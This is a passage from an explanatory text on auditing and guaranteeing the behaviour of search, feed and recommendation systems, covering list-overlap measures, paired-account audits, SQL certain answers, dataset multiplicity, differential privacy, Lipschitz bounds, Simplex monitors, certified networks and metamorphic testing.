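Like entropy, Sobol indices depend on what the analyst assumes. If the analyst assumed the rate was either 19 or 21 cents, its first-order share would fall from 17 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. The simple division into shares also requires the factors to vary independently, which they don't if the company raises the rate whenever people are waiting. Calculating the indices requires running the program with chosen data and settings, which outsiders can seldom do for a live system.

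### Comparing lists and versions

Two lists of search results or feed items can be partly the same. Jaccard overlap measures this, ignoring order, as the number of items in both lists divided by the number of different items across the two. Two lists of ten with six items in common contain 14 different items, so their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43.

Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. It describes a person who starts with the first item and continues to each further one with probability p. If A(d) is the share of the first d items that the two lists have in common, then

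RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A(d)

The sum runs over all depths d, but real lists are finite. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) notes that stopping after k items gives two identical lists a score of only 1 − p^k, which is 0.65 for ten items and p = 0.9. One remedy is to assume that the agreement at the last visible rank continues indefinitely.

Suppose yesterday's list was A, B, C, D, E and p is 0.7. Swapping A and B lowers the corrected score to 0.70, while swapping D and E lowers it only to 0.97. The Jaccard overlap is 1 in both cases. With p = 0.9, the first swap would give 0.90, so scores are comparable only if researchers use the same p. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues used 0.7, while *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used 0.9 to compare Google's ordinary results with its AI-written summaries.

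Churn is the share of requests whose output changes between two versions of a program or two snapshots of its data. The discrepancy between equally accurate models is in effect the largest churn that replacing one with another could cause. Engineers with full access can measure the effects of code and data changes separately. If they run the new code on the old data and the top result changes for 20 of 1,000 queries, the code change causes 2 per cent churn. If they run the old code on the new data and the top result changes for 150, the data change causes 15 per cent.

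Outsiders can measure only the combined effect of changes in code and data. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated the same queries about two months apart. Ordinary search was the most stable of the systems it compared, yet the links from the two dates had a Jaccard overlap of only 45 per cent, or about six links in common between lists of ten. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, reports a two-month overlap of 18 per cent for Google's AI-written summaries, or about three links in ten.

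Some of this is probably noise rather than the effect of changes in the web or in Google's program. The same survey describes measurements of four AI search services over 45 days, in which the sources cited on different days overlapped by about 0.34 to 0.42. When the measurements were repeated within 24 hours, the overlap was about as low, so most of the difference between days was probably noise.

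### Paired accounts

An auditor without internal access can measure noise by running two identical accounts at the same time. A third account differs from them in one respect, such as its location. Then

effect = difference between the third account and an identical one − difference between the identical two

The two halves of Music Lab's independent group served the same purpose for the measure U.

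In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, which extends their 2013 study of Google Search, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) found several reasons why identical searches can return different results. Google updates its index, its data centres may hold slightly different copies, and it tests changes on some users. Earlier searches can also affect the results. Someone who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters also got results about the chain's shops in Hawaii. The team therefore waited 11 minutes between searches and sent matching searches at the same moment to the same Google address.

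A team of researchers recruited 200 people with Google accounts, whose browsers ran 80 searches each. Each time, the team's computer ran the same search from two new accounts. On average, results differed between a participant and a new account 11.7 percentage points more often than between the two new accounts. The team attributed this excess to personalisation.

To find the cause, the researchers created accounts that differed in a single feature and ran 120 searches a day on them for 30 days. Only being logged in and the location of the user's IP address had a measurable effect. Age, gender and search history made no difference beyond the noise. These results describe Google in 2012 and 2013, and the researchers warned at the time that the findings might soon be out of date.

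Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, applied the same idea to groups of accounts. In April 2025 they trained 20 accounts by searching for left-leaning or right-leaning channels and watching 50 of their videos a day. They kept the 17 whose recommendations had clearly shifted to the intended side, and added five untrained accounts. They then used all 22 to open the comments on 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 US election.

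For each video, Yan and Wu ranked all pairs of accounts by how much their top ten comments differed, then compared pairs from different groups with pairs from the same group. The score is about 0 if the group makes no difference, and 1 if every pair from different groups differs more than every pair from the same group. Accounts were shown nearly the same set of comments, and the scores for that set were close to 0. When Yan and Wu compared the order of the comments, more than a quarter of the videos scored above 0.25. Jaccard overlap ignores order, so they would have found no personalisation if they had used only that measure.

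The two groups' lists differed more on videos whose comments leaned heavily to one side. It is less clear whether TikTok favoured comments that an account would agree with, because only five videos were suitable for testing this and their results were mixed.

### Tracing one purchase

Audits usually change something about a user and measure the effect on the output. In *You Might Also Like* (2011), Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues instead used changes in public recommendations to infer what individuals had bought, read or answered.

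Many shops publish lists of items that customers also bought. Suppose an attacker knows from a woman's public reviews that she owns three obscure books, on beekeeping, knots and medieval Georgia. Each purchase strengthens the link between the new item and everything she already owns. If the same cookbook appears overnight in the lists for all three books, she has probably bought it, because few other people own that combination. The attacker can learn this by watching public pages, without creating fake customers or breaking into anything.

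The method worked on several sites, though making more inferences meant lower accuracy. On LibraryThing, where people catalogue their books, it made 58 inferences per user with 50 per cent accuracy, or 6 with 90 per cent. The researchers also built a recommender like Amazon's and ran it on real film ratings from Netflix. In that test they inferred 4.5 per cent of the ratings that active users had made in a month, with 90 per cent accuracy.

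The team used Hunch, a site that published statistics about its users' answers to personal questions, to test whether the program was only guessing what similar people tend to like. For eight simulated users, the team's method got 74 per cent of the hidden answers right, while a program that predicted them from the usual links between answers got 34 per cent. The extra accuracy came from the changes that each user's own answers had caused in the statistics.

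The tests on live sites were small, with three users on LibraryThing and five volunteers on Hunch. The team couldn't check most of its inferences about Amazon, although a few of the customers later reviewed the inferred item. The method also works poorly for popular items, because one more buyer of a bestseller barely changes its list. Even so, the experiments are good evidence that a single record among thousands or millions can leave a measurable trace in the output. A reader can tell from the recommendation code that such traces are possible, but she needs the lists to find any particular one.

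### Rare cases, unseen users and later data

An output that occurs once in a million requests adds only about 0.00002 bits to the entropy, even if it is a taxi fare of a million dollars. Sobol indices reflect the size of the fare, but only if the analyst's runs include it. An audit of 1,000 requests has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it.

Averages can also hide groups of users whom the program treats differently. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024. A language model operated the accounts as 14 fictional people, with 80 accounts for each person. Of each person's accounts, 20 displayed the original age, gender and location, 20 displayed a different age, 20 a different gender and 20 a different location. Averaged over all 14 people, the changes had almost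 no effect on how much political, toxic or polarising content X added to the feed. For individual people, there were effects in both directions, about twice as many as chance would produce. About half of these effects may therefore be false alarms, but an audit that reported only the average would have missed the rest.

The choice of test cases has a similar effect. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that results for small communities were much less reproducible than those for large ones, so testing only popular communities would make the system look more stable than it is. In the study by Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, about two thirds of the variation in stability came from differences between individual questions, while topic, service and country together explained less than 5 per cent. An average over one set of questions is therefore a poor guide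 to another set. Questions the researchers wrote also got more stable answers than those from existing collections.

All these measures describe the period when the data were collected. In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated audits from several years earlier for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025). The earlier studies had found that following a creator changed recommendations the most, but in the new audit, watching videos for longer had the strongest effect. Hashtags in the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically overlapped by 10 per cent on average, compared with 35 per cent in one of the earlier studies.

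TikTok may have changed, but two problems weaken the evidence. Most of the likes and follows were missing from the account records that the team requested from TikTok, so the program may never have received them. The noise estimate also depends heavily on the method. In another of the team's tests, accounts with identical behaviour had an overlap of 25 to 38 per cent, which rose to 80 to 90 per cent when any shared hashtag counted as a match.

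Platforms could partly predict the effect of a new ranking before introducing it. In *Show me the algorithm*, Stray suggests adding some randomness to the order of items. A site that swaps its top two posts in one request out of ten and records the clicks can estimate how a ranking that always used the swapped order would perform. Stray notes that this doesn't work for effects such as posts going viral or users changing their habits. Those effects develop as people react to each other and to earlier recommendations, so a few swapped posts in an otherwise unchanged feed won't produce them.

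## What can be guaranteed without knowing the data?

A guarantee applies to every case in a stated set, including cases nobody has tried, whereas an audit describes only the requests and dates it covered. In the definition of underdetermination, K is the set of data, settings and weights that count as possible. To give a guarantee, someone chooses K and then proves something about every output in U(x). If K includes all data the program could ever receive, the only guarantees are invariants. A smaller K, such as all databases that differ from today's in one record, allows stronger guarantees, but they hold only if the real data are in K.

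### A filter at the end

The cheapest way to get an invariant is to check the output just before anyone sees it. Consider a shop:

```
items = rank(request)
for each item in items:
    if item is in stock and its price <= 500: show item
```

This program never shows an item that costs more than 500, whatever `rank` does, because the only instruction that shows anything comes after the price test. A reader can verify this from the last two lines, even if `rank` is ten thousand lines of tangled code or a model with billions of weights.

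She has to check that nothing reaches the page by another route. X's 48-hour rule, for example, doesn't cover the video carousel. The price must also stay the same between the test and the sale. If `rank` never finishes, the page stays empty, so engineers usually add a time limit.

A filter that only removes items can enforce some properties of a list but not others. It can ensure that no seller appears more than twice by counting each seller's items and removing any after the second, but it can't ensure that at least two items come from small sellers, because the list may start with fewer than two. The shop needs a reserve of suitable items from small sellers to insert when the list has too few.

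Many filters test a label that another program has assigned, so their guarantees cover only the label. Suppose one post in 1,000 is violent and a model correctly labels 95 per cent of the violent posts. A filter that removes every post labelled violent will still let through 50 violent posts out of every million posted, even though its code is correct.

Operators can use a program to filter a language model's output as the model writes it. At each step, the program discards every token that could not continue a permitted answer, and the model chooses among the rest. If the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", the model can't produce anything else, but it can still give the wrong one.

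### Answers that hold however the gaps are filled

Database researchers have a name for what one can safely conclude from incomplete records. A certain answer is one that a query would return however somebody filled in the missing values. If v(D) is the database D after filling its gaps in some way v, then

a is a certain answer to query Q if a is in Q(v(D)) for every v

Guagliardo and Libkin, in *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls*, illustrate this with a small bookseller's database. It lists three orders, numbered 1 to 3, and two payments. John paid for order 1, and Mary paid for an order whose number is missing. Which orders are unpaid?

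| Missing order number | Unpaid orders |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| Any other number | 2 and 3 |

No order appears in every row, so the query has no certain answers. The table does prove the weaker claim that at least one order is unpaid. From that, a bookseller can decide whether to send any reminders, but not whom to send them to.

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, doesn't compute certain answers. It treats any comparison with a missing value as "unknown", and keeps a row only if the condition is true. A query for customers who have paid for order 2 or for some order other than 2 returns only John, although Mary must qualify whatever the missing number is. A query for customers who have not paid for any listed order returns Mary, because SQL treats the lack of a definite match between her payment and an order as no match. Libkin gives a more extreme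 example, a query for the values in one table that are not in another. A single missing value in the second table makes it return nothing, however many values the first table has.

Guagliardo and Libkin report tests on a standard business database with randomly deleted values. Every query they tested returned some answers that weren't certain, even when only 0.5 per cent of the values that could be missing were missing. The queries all involved some form of negation ("not"), which causes the uncertain answers. SQL returns only certain answers to queries without negation.

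Finding all the certain answers can take far too long. If 20 values are missing and each could be any of ten numbers, there are 10^20 ways to complete the database, and for queries with negation no known method is fast in every case. The researchers therefore use an approximation. To find what is in A but not in B, their program keeps only rows that are certainly in A and that could not match any row possibly in B. It never returns an uncertain answer, though it may miss a certain one. In the tests it missed none of the certain answers that ordinary SQL had found. Half of the queries took less than 4 per cent longer than normal. Some ran at half the normal speed on a one-gigabyte database and a quarter on ten gigabytes. Others ran more than a thousand times faster, because the program quickly found that there were no answers to return. *Coping with Incomplete Data* (Console, Guagliardo and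 colleagues, 2020) surveys further approximations, including probabilistic ones.

*Best Answers over Incomplete Data* points out that queries commonly have few certain answers or none. The method suits someone who has nearly all the records. An outsider studying a search engine has none of them, so the only certain answers are those she could already prove from the code.

### When some of the training data may be wrong

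A learned model's weights depend on training data that may contain mistakes. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) examines how a prediction would change if the developers had trained the model on corrected data. Nobody knows which version of the data is correct, so the paper defines a set of plausible versions and finds the range of predictions that models trained on them would make.

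For least-squares regression, which fits a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) to the data, they can calculate this range exactly. If X holds the features of the training examples and y their labels, the prediction for a new case x is

prediction = z · y, where z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

So the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights in z don't depend on the labels at all.

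Suppose the training points are at 1, 2 and 3, their labels are 10, 20 and 30, and we want a prediction at 4. The weights are −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3, which gives

−2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 20 + 4/3 × 30 = 40

If any one label may be wrong by up to 3, the prediction moves most when the error is in the label with the largest weight, by up to 4/3 × 3 = 4. The prediction therefore lies between 36 and 44. A lender that approves everyone who scores above 35 would approve this applicant whichever label is wrong. With a cut-off of 42, a single wrong label could change the decision. If two labels may be wrong, the range widens to 34 to 46, and the decision could change even with the cut-off at 35.

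The same method works for large data sets. The program multiplies the size of each label's weight by the largest possible error, then adds up the k largest results, where k is the number of labels that may be wrong. It doesn't have to try every combination of wrong labels, and there are about 2.6 × 10^23 combinations for ten wrong labels among 1,000.

Meyer and colleagues tried this on three yes-or-no tasks: predicting whether a person in Wisconsin earned over $50,000, whether a lender approved a mortgage, and whether a handwritten digit was a 1 or a 7. The table shows the percentage of predictions that could not change, no matter which labels were wrong.

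| Labels that may be wrong | Income | Mortgages | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.1 | 93.9 | 98.3 |
| 1% | 50.7 | 61.3 | 84.4 |
| 2% | 23.3 | 33.7 | 60.8 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 0.4 | 13.1 |

These are worst cases, because the calculation uses the errors that would most change each person's result, whereas real mistakes would partly cancel out. The other half of the income predictions at 1 per cent could therefore change, but that doesn't make them likely to. A prediction that can't change can still be wrong, and the most accurate mortgage model was right only 61.9 per cent of the time.

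The results also depend on which errors the analyst considers plausible, and the analyst can't decide that from statistics alone. Someone who suspects pay discrimination could assume that women's recorded salaries are up to $10,000 too low, or that men's are too high, and the two assumptions give different sets of data. On the income task, no prediction was safe if 12 per cent of all labels could be wrong, but over 60 per cent were safe if the errors could only be among white people recorded as high earners.

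The exact method works only for linear models, and Meyer and colleagues say an exact answer is impractical even for decision trees. They also tested a faster approximation that puts a range around each learned weight. It checked 10,000 income predictions in 31 seconds, compared with 384 for the exact method, but its ranges were much wider. In one comparison with 2 per cent of labels in doubt, 80 per cent of predictions were safe, but the approximation could not prove any of them safe.

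Developers can make more predictions safe from errors in the data by penalising large weights during training, but the model loses some accuracy. With an extreme penalty, the model makes the same prediction for everyone, whatever errors the data contains.

### Limiting one record's influence

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, builds a limit of this kind into the program. A randomised program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

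Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. An outcome with a probability of 0.5 per cent stays below 0.56 per cent.

The usual way to achieve this is to add noise. Suppose the news site publishes how many people have read an article, counting each person once. It draws a random number z, with probability density proportional to e^(−|z|/10), and adds it to the count. Removing one reader lowers the true count by 1. This shifts the distribution of the published figure by 1, which changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/10). The published figure is off by 10 on average, which hardly matters for an article with 40,000 readers but makes the figure useless for an article with 12.

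The guarantee holds whatever the other records are, so the site can give it without describing its data. It would also hinder attacks like the one that identified purchases from changes in public recommendation lists. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of records it must cover grows. Fifty records can change a probability by a factor of e^(50 × 0.1) = e^5, or about 148, so a probability of 0.5 per cent could rise to 74 per cent. The guarantee therefore gives almost no protection against someone who runs fifty fake accounts. Publishing fifty noisy figures based on the same person's record has the same effect, so a site that updates its count every day loses most of the protection within weeks.

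Organisations often choose a much larger ε to keep their figures accurate. The US Census Bureau set it at 17.14 for the records of people in its 2020 redistricting data, which allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 28 million. The noise may protect people much better than that in practice, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

Under differential privacy, someone who lacks one record can predict the probabilities of the outputs almost as well as someone who has it. But even someone who has every record can no longer reproduce the exact output, because the added noise makes it depend on the random input r.

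### Small changes in, small changes out

A similar guarantee for deterministic programs is that a small change in the data causes only a small change in the output. A program is K-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most K times as much as its input. (This K is a number, not the set of possible data.) The bound on how far edited links can move PageRank scores is a guarantee of this type.

Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, developed a largely automatic way to prove such guarantees from code. The main difficulty is the if-statement, because a tiny change in the input can send the program down the other branch. Their method proves that each branch is continuous on its own and then checks that both give the same result at the boundary. Take their example:

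```
if x > 2: x = x/2
otherwise: x = −5x + 11
```

At x = 2, both branches give 1, so the output doesn't jump. The steeper branch multiplies changes in x by 5, so the program is 5-Lipschitz. The discount on Spanish electricity bills fails the continuity check, because it drops to zero just above the income limit.

Sorting passes the check, even though a sorting program is full of if-statements. If every number in a list changes by at most 1, every number in the sorted list also changes by at most 1. When two numbers swap places, they are nearly equal, so it makes little difference which comes first. But the guarantee doesn't cover which item ends up in each position, so a tiny change in the read counts can still put a different headline at the top of the news page, as with near-ties in search results.

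A route planner also has one output that is easy to bound, the shortest travel time, and one that isn't, the route itself. If two routes take 10.0 and 10.1 minutes, and the first slows down by 0.2 minutes, the shortest travel time rises by only 0.1 minutes, but the planner sends the driver along different roads. Most of what feeds and search engines show people is, like the route, hard to bound.

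Chaudhuri and colleagues tested their method on 13 classic algorithms known to be continuous. It proved continuity for 11 of them but failed on quicksort and one other. For nine of the 11, it also found the best possible value of K. For one shortest-path algorithm, it proved a bound of N² instead of N, where N is the number of road segments. If the travel time on each of 1,000 segments changes by up to a second, the total for the fastest route can change by at most 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. The proved limit is a million seconds, or more than 11 days, which is correct but too loose for a driver to use. For another algorithm, the bound was also correct but exponential in N³.

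The researchers concede that complete software systems are rarely continuous, and propose using the method on parts of them. Designers can also remove some jumps. If the electricity discount fell gradually to zero over the 2,000 euros above the limit, going one euro over the limit would cost a household with a 600-euro bill about 13 cents instead of 255 euros. Someone who knew her income only roughly could then estimate her discount. The government would have to pay for more discounts, or lower the limit.

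### A simple program in reserve

Engineers can use a complex controller without proving anything about it if they pair it with a simple one. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex program normally has control while a small monitor checks the system. If the system is about to leave the range in which the simple program can keep it safe, the monitor switches control to the simple program. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simple program. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example, since its backup controller used the older, well-understood control rules of the 747.

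Suppose a learned program drives a car, and the simple program only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared. Every tenth of a second, the monitor calculates what would happen if the learned program accelerated as hard as possible until the next check. At 20 metres per second, with a maximum acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the car would travel 2.0 metres in that time and reach 20.3 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes another 20.3²/(2 × 5) = 41.2 metres. The learned program may keep control if the nearest obstacle is more than 43.2 metres away; otherwise the monitor brakes.

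While the car can still stop in time, the monitor lets the learned program continue only if the car will also be able to stop in time at the next check. So a car that starts at a safe distance provably never hits a stationary obstacle, however badly the learned program drives.

The guarantee holds only if the figures are right. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs twice the braking distance, and the guarantee fails. Cautious figures avoid this but make the monitor brake unnecessarily, so the car drives less well than the learned program could.

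Data-driven software can use the same design when it has a safe fallback. A shop could switch to a fixed list price whenever its pricing program produces a price outside an allowed range, and a feed could show posts in order of time if its ranking program fails. The range has to be chosen carefully, because a monitor that allowed rises of up to 30 per cent a day would not have stopped the two booksellers' prices, which rose by 27 per cent a day. For a feed, a safe range is hard even to define, because engineers have no formula for predicting whether it will mislead people like the one they have for a car's stopping distance.

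### Certified models

Researchers can also prove properties of a trained network with fixed weights. One method uses the range arithmetic of abstract interpretation, which engineers also use to check flight software. If part of a network computes max(0, 2a − b), with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output is between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier passes such ranges from layer to layer until it has a range for each final score. As in other programs, these ranges tend to become too wide, so verifiers add more precise limits or split the problem into cases.

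Proving how a network will behave has worked best for small networks. In 2017, researchers at Stanford used a program called Reluplex to analyse networks for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and about 13,000 weights. They proved, for example, that most of these networks never report that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. By 2025, leading verifiers such as α,β-CROWN could handle image networks with millions of weights, but usually only for very small changes to a particular image.

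Networks trained to allow those guarantees are much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, ordinary networks classify more than 95 per cent of the photographs correctly. Among networks trained to make range-based proofs easier, typically with about 17 million weights, the best classify little more than half correctly. For about 35 per cent of the photographs, a verifier can prove that the answer is right and stays right if every colour value changes by up to 8 steps out of 255.

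A second method builds the limit into the network. If no score can change by more than the input does, and the top score leads the next by 0.6, no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the answer. Such networks have become much larger, and *LipNeXt*, a 2026 paper, describes image classifiers with one to two billion weights. But the guarantee still covers only tiny changes, not a new photograph of the same object from another angle. A typical test allows a total distance of 1, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with colour values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 values, this is less than one brightness step out of 255 for each value.

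For language models, it is hard to say which changes to a prompt should not change the answer. Adding "not" changes one word and may reverse the right answer. Differential privacy provides a guarantee about the training data instead of the prompt. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained with differential privacy at ε = 2. Apart from a very small probability of failure, any one training sequence of 1,024 tokens can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. The guarantee is much weaker for a fact that appears in many sequences. Google reported that the model performed about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

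VaultGemma has less than half a per cent as many weights as Qwen3-235B, and its answers can't be predicted from its guarantee. The guarantees for the certified image classifiers do fix some answers, but a reader has to run the verifier to find out which.

### Tests that need no right answer

A property that nobody can prove may still be testable. Nobody knows the correct list of recommendations, so a tester has nothing to compare a recommender's output with. Metamorphic testing instead compares the program's outputs with each other. Michiels, Verachtert and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework and Toolkit for Testing the Correctness of Recommendation Algorithms*, illustrate it with remainders. Adding y to x must not change the remainder when x is divided by y, so a program that gives different remainders for 17 and 22 when dividing by 5 has a fault. The tester can detect this without knowing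 that the correct remainder is 2.

On the news site, doubling every read count leaves the front page unchanged, and giving an article an extra read never lowers its position. A reader can prove both properties from the three lines of code. If the code were secret or too complicated for a proof, a tester with a copy of the program could check both properties on invented data.

Michiels and colleagues built a test suite that includes this type of test and ran it on four popular recommender packages. The packages' own tests already covered most of their code, but the new tests revealed some bugs and several undocumented requirements.

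Khirbat, Castells and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Recommender System*, tested GPT-3.5, already an old language model by then. They gave it a person's film ratings and asked for five recommendations, then changed the prompt in ways that should not have mattered. They compared the lists using rank-biased overlap and Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other.

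| Change to the prompt | Kendall's τ | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Ratings doubled, so 2/5 becomes 4/10 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| One added to ratings, so 2/5 becomes 3/6 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Random words inserted | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Spaces inserted within words | 0.06 | 0.47 |

The first row shows the noise between identical prompts, so most of the drop in the other rows comes from the changes. Rescaling the ratings affected the order of the films much more than the choice of films, as the two lists still shared 81 per cent of their items.

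A failed test is strong evidence of a fault only if the two inputs should give the same output. In Khirbat and colleagues' example of doubled ratings, the new prompt says that 1 is the lowest rating, although doubling can't produce a rating below 2. A film with the lowest rating on the old scale is therefore slightly above the lowest on the new one, which could justify different recommendations. Passing is even weaker evidence, since a recommender that ignored the ratings and showed everyone the same five films would pass all four tests.
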